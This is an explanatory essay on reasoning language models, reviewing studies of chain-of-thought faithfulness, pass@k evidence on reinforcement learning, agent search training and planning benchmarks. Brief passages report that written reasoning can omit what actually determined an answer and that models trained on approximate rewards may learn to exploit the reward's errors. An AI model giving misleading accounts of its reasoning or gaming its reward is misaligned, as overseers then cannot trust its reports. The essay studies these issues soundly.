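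Changing the reasoning effort of a finished model isolates the effect more cleanly, because the weights stay the same. In the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score rose steadily from low to maximum effort. But with effort set to none, Astra scored higher than at low effort, and the run cost almost twice as much as the one at maximum effort. The setting is therefore a poor measure of total computation.

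R1 uses more tokens on complex problems than on simple ones, adjusting its effort as LeCun said people do, though it sometimes uses more than it needs on the simple ones. It is still a model that predicts one token after another, with no second network to choose its answers. LeCun was therefore wrong, for math and code, to expect that deliberate reasoning would need a very different design. He was right that the amount of computation per token is fixed, and R1 doesn't have the abstract search he wanted. High contest scores also don't show that R1 would suggest using the headrest.

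### Do the written steps do the work?

A reward for correct answers doesn't require the answer to depend on the reasoning. A model could settle on an answer immediately and then write a plausible explanation. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer early. They call their measure the causal importance of reasoning (CIR):

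CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning and pₖ is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer's probability is the same after one line of reasoning as after all of it, CIR is near zero.

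A second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether the text makes sense on its own. The researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model reaches the same answer both times.

Yu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and reasoning tasks, rewarding correct answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks that involved transforming a grid of numbers, for example, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On geometry problems, however, the model wrote out slopes and equations and used them.

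They then trained separate copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies did about 5 points better on average than the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. So the written steps mattered on some tasks and a single pass was enough on others, which fits the theorems about written steps.

A shortcut can also keep a model from finding a better method. The researchers chose eight tasks on which both measures were near zero and fine-tuned the model on explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. With at least 64 explanations, CIR after reinforcement learning rose from about 0.05 to about 0.4, and accuracy reached roughly 50 to 63 percent, whereas it had leveled off near 30 percent without the explanations. The extra accuracy probably came from the methods in the explanations,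 because directly rewarding causal importance or sufficiency improved those measures but left accuracy about the same.

These results come from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far smaller than the leading systems, and from tasks that the 3-billion-parameter model could already partly do. A model also scores low on CIR if it finds the answer in the first few lines and spends the rest of a long text checking it. R1's long calculations may therefore still contribute to its answers, but the experiment does show that a higher score after reasoning training isn't proof that the model now deliberates.

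Other experiments change the reasoning instead of cutting it short. Yu and colleagues cite work from 2023 that altered parts of the text, measured the effect on the answer, and found that better performance need not mean greater reliance on the reasoning. Several studies from 2025 found that chains of thought can leave out information that determined the answer. The text is therefore an unreliable record of why a model answered as it did, but the model may still have needed the steps it wrote down.

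### Tasks that nobody can replay

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this kind of training requires tasks that have a checkable answer and are also "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. In coding, they can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and test all the results.

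Patel's main example is AI agents using a computer as a person does. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website, but he says progress has been slower than in coding and math. A company can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon will detect and block them. Developers can build copies of sites and programs for agents to practice on, but that takes a lot of labor.

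This case is suggestive but doesn't isolate the cause. Patel mentions that models see less high-quality visual material in pretraining and that video fills the context window quickly. He also expects computer use to improve a lot once models can build faithful copies of the software themselves. DeepSeek's experience gives his argument some independent support. Guo and colleagues made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because each test took too long, and R1 improved only modestly there. But the obstacle was slow testing, since developers can copy a software project and rerun its tests as often as their resources allow.

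The objection is stronger for winning an election or building a company. The result may take years, and nobody can restart the campaign with one decision changed. GRPO can't learn from a single attempt, because that attempt's reward equals the group average. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), doesn't need a group. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that PPO commonly uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. But that network needs experience to make good estimates, and there are few comparable campaigns to learn from.

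The optimists Patel describes concede that models learn from data about a millionth as efficiently as people do. They reply that a company pays for training only once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If training produces a good enough general problem solver, the model could learn what it needs about a particular campaign or company from its context window, and nobody would have to replay the campaign.

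### Work without checkable answers

That reply holds only if gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work. DeepSeek's scores at successive stages of training offer some early evidence. The table gives percentages for R1 before and after its first round of reinforcement learning, which concentrated on reasoning, and for the finished model. In the last two tests, a language model judges open-ended responses.

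| Test | Before | After reasoning-focused training | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest math | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended requests | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

Training on reasoning helped a little on one open-ended test and hurt on the other. The large gains came later, mostly in the final round of reinforcement learning, when DeepSeek added rewards from a network that predicts which response people would prefer. Some of the final Arena-Hard gain may have come from training that closely resembled the test, since DeepSeek used that benchmark's prompt format to collect the preferences for its reward network. These tests measure how well responses please a judge, which is only one part of open-ended work, so the weak transfer doesn't rule out better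 transfer to planning or research.

Developers can extend the training by finding other sources of reward. Yang and colleagues list written scoring guides, language models as judges, agreement among a model's own answers, and observable results in an environment. These methods allow training on tasks such as creative writing, where many answers can be good, but the reward then only approximates what people want, and a model may learn to exploit the reward's errors. In its final round of training, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked this kind of exploitation.

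Patel is unsure whether training on a far wider range of checkable tasks would produce general ability. One reason for his doubt is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel infers that skill at short jobs may not carry over to long jobs, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about the length of the text, which a developer can address by training on longer texts. That training wouldn't help with a job that has no checkable result.

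## Whether reinforcement learning creates ability or draws it out

Higher scores after reinforcement learning don't show whether the training created an ability or, as Aschenbrenner's argument suggests, drew out one the model already had. To find out, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem before and after training.

### What many attempts reveal

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

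pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.30 and problem B with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.5 |

Before training, the model almost certainly solves A within 256 attempts, and it solves B with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994. After training, it never solves B, although the average success rate of a single attempt has nearly tripled. The trained model solves more problems on average when each gets six or fewer attempts, and the base model solves more from seven attempts on.

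For a real problem, p is unknown, so researchers sample n attempts and count the correct ones, c. The chance that k attempts drawn from those n include at least one that is correct is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B on math problems, before and after reinforcement learning. They ran similar tests on programming and on math problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and generally overtook them. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate math and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about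 9 percent more of the problems with 128 attempts per problem.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 new ones. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
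| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the last 300 training steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4. But three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier test. The more consistent result is that most of the trained model's lead disappears when both models get many attempts.

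A model with 256 attempts can guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and for 5 of 6 on the 2024 AIME contest. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because code must pass a set of tests.

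The trained and base models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 plus four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model didn't. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's solutions, gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long chains of thought from R1, and it beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Distillation apparently did add ability, so the limit they found came from reinforcement learning as they tested it, not from the network's small size.

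### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think pass@k overstates what base models can do. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each chain several times and checked some of its judgments themselves.

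The base model caught up again on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more informative because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so it can't have memorized the solutions. The advantage was much less clear on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

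Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Let p_c be the share of chains that are sound, α the chance that a sound chain gives the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound chain. With large groups of attempts, the average advantage of a sound chain in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, is

(1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 20 percent of chains are sound, and that sound chains succeed 90 percent of the time and unsound ones 10 percent. Sound chains then get an average advantage of about 1.5 and unsound ones about −0.4, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The result depends on α being larger than β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a flawed method happens to give right answers, and in their own training run many correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

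This is a good reply to the claim that training only makes models better at producing answers. It is weaker evidence of new ability, because the formula describes how training favors sound chains that the model already produces, and if p_c is zero there are none to favor. The AIME gap suggests that some sound solutions were very rare in the base model, but that depends on grading by a small model, which Wen and colleagues admit is fallible.

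### Problems gained and problems lost

Average pass@256 can also hide gains, because a model may learn to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (complete runs through the training problems), with eight attempts per problem in each epoch, and tested it on 976 problems from three other problem sets. The base model solved 711 of these at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265.

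After two epochs, the model could solve 70 of those 265 problems. After 20 epochs, it could solve only 38 of the 265 and could no longer solve 152 of the original 711, a net loss of 114 problems.

Chen and colleagues blame what they call overtraining. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts practically certain. More training on that problem therefore can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it can make the model produce its most common solutions even more often, at the expense of others it may need for other problems. On two of the test sets, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

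Some of the gains are probably luck. If a model's success rate on a problem stays the same and it succeeds only once across two rounds of 256 attempts, that success is as likely to come in the second round as in the first. If it succeeds five times, the chance that all five come in the second round is only about 3 percent. Of the 70 problems gained by epoch 2, 27 had at least two correct attempts and only three had at least five. With hundreds of problems in the test, chance could explain even some of those three. The evidence for the losses is stronger, because the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

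The team also tried training only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version, which gives most weight to such problems, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests. The gains were at most 0.4 points except on the 2025 AIME, where the gain was 10 points, or three problems.

ProRL, a 2025 project, trained for longer. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers suspected that earlier experiments had used a single subject, such as math, and had stopped before the model could explore enough. The developers reported new reasoning patterns after longer training but acknowledged losses in pass@k. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that more epochs on the same math problems make these losses worse, so any benefit from longer training may depend on more varied problems. AceReason-Nemotron, another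 2025 project, reported significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems whose answers are hard to guess.

### Can training reward what a model never produces?

There is a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can't create ability at all. The training algorithm learns from the model's own attempts, and its average update has the form

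Σ π(y) × A(y) × ∇log π(y), summed over every possible output y

Here π(y) is the probability that the model produces y, A(y) is the output's advantage, and ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that makes y more probable. An output with zero probability never appears among the attempts, so it contributes nothing. On this argument, training can only shift probability among outputs that already have a nonzero probability, a set called the support.

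If an ability counts as new only when the model would have failed before training after any number of attempts, then almost nothing counts as new, including what a model gains from distillation. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it could in principle produce any text. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution.

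In practice, the number of attempts limits what training can reward. With eight attempts in each of 20 epochs, a model gets 160 tries at each training problem. If its success rate stays at one in 1,000, it has about a 15 percent chance of finding a solution to reward. At one in a million, the chance is about one in 6,000. Yue and colleagues add that attempts far from what the base model would normally write are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps the model's outputs close to the base model's. Programs that learned Go from scratch had far fewer possible actions at each turn than a language model has at each step.

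Training on some problems can change a model's success rate on others, because the same weights serve every problem. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 10 percent of the time would solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 percent, the model would solve it 35 percent of the time, even though it never saw a correct solution to it. The original model already had a nonzero chance of producing the solution, but for any practical number of attempts, the ability is new.

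Penalties can also move probability toward solutions that the model hasn't found. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Chen and colleagues gave each failure a reward of −1 and trained on that penalty even when every attempt failed. This makes the sampled mistakes less likely and all other outputs more likely, including any correct solutions. Their improvement on difficult tests suggests that this can work, though the model could already solve many of the problems that it failed eight times. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts 66 percent of the time.

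### Selecting and combining skills

Experimenters can test what training adds by controlling which methods a model knows beforehand. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. It has only eleven numbers, written as made-up symbols, and sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In some problems, the model is given the starting number and applies a series of operations, so it can simply work forward. In others, it is given the result and has to find the starting number, which is better done by undoing the operations from the end.

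The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the model on problems with two to five steps, using forward solutions, backward solutions, or a mixture. All three reached about 80 percent accuracy. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The forward-only model leveled off near 60 percent and the backward-only model near 50, while the model trained on the mixture reached at least 95 percent on both kinds of problem.

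Most of that gain came because the mixed model, which had chosen between methods at random, learned to choose the right one for each problem. It also made fewer mistakes in carrying out the method. The single-method models never learned the other method, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new reasoning pattern emerge in any of their reinforcement learning runs. When 90 percent of the training problems suited forward reasoning, about 90 percent of the solutions came to use it. The rise of "wait" in R1-Zero may likewise reflect more frequent use of a habit that the base model already had.

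Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite other controlled experiments that found reinforcement learning lets models combine skills and extend them to harder problems. They also see models get better at chaining complex steps, but count this as improvement of an existing method. They found that models improved on harder problems only when the reinforcement learning problems were harder than those in the fine-tuning data.

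The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A nine-step solution uses the same operations as a five-step one, but a model that can reliably complete only the shorter one can't do the longer job. For someone deciding whether to give a model that job, being able to combine more steps is a new ability. Chollet would want to know whether the model can find a method nobody taught it, and in this experiment it didn't.

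### Agents that can look things up

All the comparisons so far involve models that answer without outside help. Yue and colleagues suggested that agents might gain more from reinforcement learning, because an environment can give them information their own text doesn't contain. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction. Increasing k gives the agent more fresh starts, while increasing T gives it more chances to use what it found in one round to decide what to do in the next.

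Zhai and colleagues used two kinds of question that require two searches. A bridge question might ask for the nationality of a film's director. The agent can search for the film to find the director's name, and then search for that person. A comparison question names both things to look up. There were 100 questions of each kind, and each question came with ten paragraphs to search. As a control, they used 100 math problems without a search tool.

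The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already received some post-training. The researchers trained one copy by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and fine-tuned another on worked examples for the same questions. They then sampled 64 attempts per test question at each of several values of T. The table gives the percentage of bridge questions solved when T = 5.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
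|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.3 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5 | 54.1 | 69.0 | 81 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 27.4 | 48.9 | 64.1 | 73 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt and better with many, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. With 64 attempts, it solved five bridge questions that the starting model never did and failed one that the starting model had solved. It also gained five and lost one on comparison questions, but fine-tuning did almost as well there. On math, both models solved 84 problems.

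Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do, but a net gain of four questions is weak evidence for this. They estimate that the agent plausibly gained 2 to 8 bridge questions and lost 1 to 5, so the ranges overlap. Their method also treats a question with no success in 64 attempts as one the model can never solve, but a model with a 1 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 53 percent chance of failing all 64. The result also changed during training, since the model had solved only 78 bridge questions 150 steps earlier.

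Zhai and colleagues' account of the mechanism fits better with drawing out an ability than with creating one. The trained agent's searches looked much like the starting model's, and it used about as many different sequences of them (45 per question, compared with 40). On the five newly solved questions, the starting model usually found the right first paragraph but didn't use it properly for the second search, while the trained agent copied the needed name directly into that search. The paper describes this as "reweighting" strategies the model already had. If training did only that, the new successes were rare before training but possible, which conflicts with the paper's claim that the starting model couldn't reach them with any number of attempts.

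The results for T also don't fully match the theory. In 64 attempts, the starting model solved 3 percent of bridge questions with no searches, 67 percent with one, 76 percent with two and 77 percent with five. One search was enough for most of these questions, perhaps because a lucky query found the paragraph with the answer, although Zhai and colleagues say that a bridge question can't be answered with one search. The trained agent also gained little beyond two searches, so it hadn't learned to carry out longer investigations.

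They also offer a proof that allowing more rounds can never lower the score. Yet on comparison questions, the starting model's pass@1 fell from 31.6 percent with two rounds to 18.6 percent with five. The proof assumes that a model will leave spare rounds unused, but a real agent may keep searching and abandon a good answer.

The reinforcement-learning model solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Fine-tuning reduced the number of different search sequences to about 15 per question. Imitation therefore narrowed this model's range, although distillation from R1 had extended another model's. The training examples may explain the difference, because R1's were long chains of thought from a stronger model, while Zhai and colleagues built theirs from short templates.

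### From small models to the frontier

These experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were small. Zhai and colleagues' agent learned from 16,000 attempts, about 0.3 percent as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A larger run can find and reward rarer solutions, and more varied tasks can teach steps that carry over to new problems. But a stronger base model already solves more problems occasionally, so training has more ability to draw out and less to add. The small experiments don't show which effect is larger in frontier models.

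Many of the results also come from one family of models, Qwen. Nobody outside the company that develops Qwen knows exactly what its pretraining data contained, so its base models may have solved some older test problems by recall. Chen and colleagues add that part of the early gain from reinforcement learning comes from models learning to put the answer where the grading program looks for it. Both effects may be smaller in other models.

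Experiments on small models are enough to show that a large rise in pass@1 doesn't prove a model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Training that only makes solutions more reliable is still valuable, because a base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is little help to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

A developer could run a better test on a frontier model. It would give the base model thousands of attempts at new problems whose solutions a program can check in full, such as formal proofs. It would then take the problems the base model never solved and count how many the trained model solves repeatedly. Outsiders can't run this test when the developer keeps the base model private.

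## Tests of planning and long chains of steps

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal under stated rules. LeCun counts it among the things language models lack. Puzzles are a convenient test of this claim because a short program can check any plan. But they also test whether a model can carry out a long plan without a mistake, which is a different skill, and some of the dispute over planning comes from confusing the two.

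### Blocksworld and harder puzzles

*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a Blocksworld problem with four blocks. Block 3 is on block 1, which is on block 4, and block 2 is on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. Block 3 is already on block 1, but the planner has to move it to free block 4. One plan takes eight actions: lift block 3 and put it down, lift block 1 and put it down, lift block 2 and stack it on block 4, then lift block 3 and stack it back on block 1.

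Researchers at Arizona State University released a set of such tests as *PlanBench* (2022) and found that even GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld problems. They have since tested new models on 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. The disguised version that egg syntax cited is called Mystery Blocksworld.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that the best model before o1-preview solved 62.6 percent of the ordinary problems. The 57.6 percent that egg syntax quoted was the best score with a worked example in the prompt. On the disguised problems, GPT-4 solved only 10 percent even when the researchers gave it the key for translating the words back.

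O1-preview's scores rose to 97.8 percent on the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent on the disguised ones, but it solved only 37.3 percent when random strings replaced the words, and only 23.6 percent of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 actions. Of 100 unsolvable problems, it recognized 27 as unsolvable and produced a full but wrong plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

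Some later models get nearly perfect scores on these tests. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent without help on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but it solved every problem in three of the four sets when used in a scaffold built around PDDL, a formal language for planning problems.

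In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds and gave the models no tools. The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| System | Ordinary tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 |
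|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Recognizing the tasks doesn't seem to explain how well Gemini coped when every name was replaced by a random string. Its reasoning showed that it often still recognized four of the eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld, which could have helped it. But it lost 7 of the 104 tasks it had solved on those four kinds, and only 7 of 141 on the four kinds it never recognized.

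The claim that language models can't plan from stated rules is therefore out of date. The models still use far more computation than the conventional planners, which ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit. The test also accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

### A model that proposes and a program that checks

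Subbarao Kambhampati, one of PlanBench's creators, argued that models could help with planning even if they couldn't plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes his design, which works as a loop:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. External programs check the plan, for example by testing whether each action is legal and whether the last one reaches the goal.
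3. If the plan fails, the scaffold tells the model what went wrong and asks for another.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes every check.

The system then outputs only correct plans, provided the checker has the right rules. Valmeekam and colleagues report that this design solved 82 percent of a subset of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems and 70 percent of a set of package-delivery problems. GPT-4 alone had solved about 35 percent of the full Blocksworld set, so the gain was large, although the comparison is rough because the problem sets differed.

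Repeated guessing could explain much of that gain. If a model has a 35 percent chance of solving a problem and the checker never errs, the probability that at least one of four independent guesses is correct is 1 − 0.65⁴ ≈ 82 percent, even without feedback. Real problems vary in difficulty, so it would take more guesses in practice. The loop can't help much when the model almost never proposes a correct plan. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 disguised problems, and at that rate 15 guesses would succeed only about 2.5 percent of the time.

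Kambhampati credits the model with no planning ability in this design, which seems to understate its role. If each of 16 steps offered five legal actions, there would be about 150 billion possible sequences, and a checker paired with a random generator would almost never find a plan. The model narrows the options, and the checker works out what each action does. LeCun's idea of planning requires both, so it is fairer to credit the planning to the whole system. This kind of scaffold compensates for the model's poor grasp of consequences, but only where someone can write the checker.

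In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati also argued that fine-tuning a model on planning problems only turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory. That was a reasonable explanation for models that failed when the words changed, but it is harder to apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved most of the same tasks when they were reworded so that it didn't recognize them.

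Other designs search over candidate solutions without an outside checker. *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (2026) describes two. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer. Tree of Thoughts has the model extend several partial solutions, rate them, and return to an earlier one if the current one looks bad. Both can be used where nobody can write a checker, but a model that misunderstands a rule may also approve plans that break it.

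### How errors multiply

LeCun is known for an argument that long outputs are bound to go wrong. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability e, independently of the other steps. It gets one step right with probability 1 − e, two steps with probability (1 − e)², and n steps with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1 percent error rate per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004 percent.

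By the same formula, a model with a 1 percent error rate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, while one with a 0.1 percent error rate has an even chance of completing about 693. Better accuracy alone can therefore let a model finish much longer jobs, which fits Douglas and Bricken's explanation of why early agents failed.

Checking each step helps even more. Suppose the model tries every step three times and the scaffold takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, and the chance of that is at most

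3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 0.01, this is about 0.0003. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 percent to about 97 percent, and the computation triples.

This calculation assumes that the three attempts fail independently. If the model misreads a certain position the same way every time, all three votes will be wrong. If a tenth of the errors are of this kind, the model always fails on one step in 1,000, and no number of votes can raise the chance of completing 100 steps above about 90 percent. LeCun's formula also treats every mistake as final, but a model that notices a mistake can sometimes undo it, as R1-Zero did when it went back to its original equation.

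### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested long solutions directly, using four puzzles whose size they could vary: Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Blocksworld, and a game of swapping checkers. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

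Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without reasoning training. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning models did better even when both kinds used the same amount of computation. On the hardest ones, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which scores fell to zero, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

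Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi collapsed at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. Giving the models the solution procedure didn't help. This is the paper's most informative result because it shows that the models failed to carry out a plan they already had.

The researcher Alex Lawsen quickly replied to the paper with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He objected that the longest solutions were too long for the models to output, and that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted those puzzles as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and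 they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

The objection about River Crossing was right, and Apple's revised paper drops the impossible puzzles. But the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the models' accuracy collapsed well before that. He replies that the models chose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in eight-disk puzzles typically came at around move 40, which stopping early can't explain.

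Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it did much better than Apple's results suggest. It reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, since the smaller puzzles were harder because few sequences of moves solve them.

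Other researchers reran the puzzles with tools. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) found that reasoning models with tools outperformed models without reasoning at various levels of difficulty. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) attributes the collapse to the test setup. The Decoder reports that models in that paper's experiments solved harder puzzles once they had tools.

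Apple replies that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That is fair for a puzzle as famous as Tower of Hanoi, but its fame also makes the original failures poor evidence about planning, because the solution is in textbooks and doesn't have to be worked out. The collapse mainly showed that models of early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences. Newer models may be more reliable, since GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps in Corrêa and colleagues' tests.

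### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model reliable by checking every move. They gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Their scaffold makes a separate request for each move. The request contains the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. The scaffold throws out any response that is too long or has the wrong format, because the researchers had found that such responses were more often wrong. It keeps sampling until one answer has appeared three more times than any other, and then passes the resulting position to the next request.

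If a single vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With a 1 percent error rate, a lead of three gives about a 34 percent chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four gives about 99 percent. GPT-4.1 mini's short responses were wrong only about once in 1,000 times, so a lead of three was enough. The system made every move correctly.

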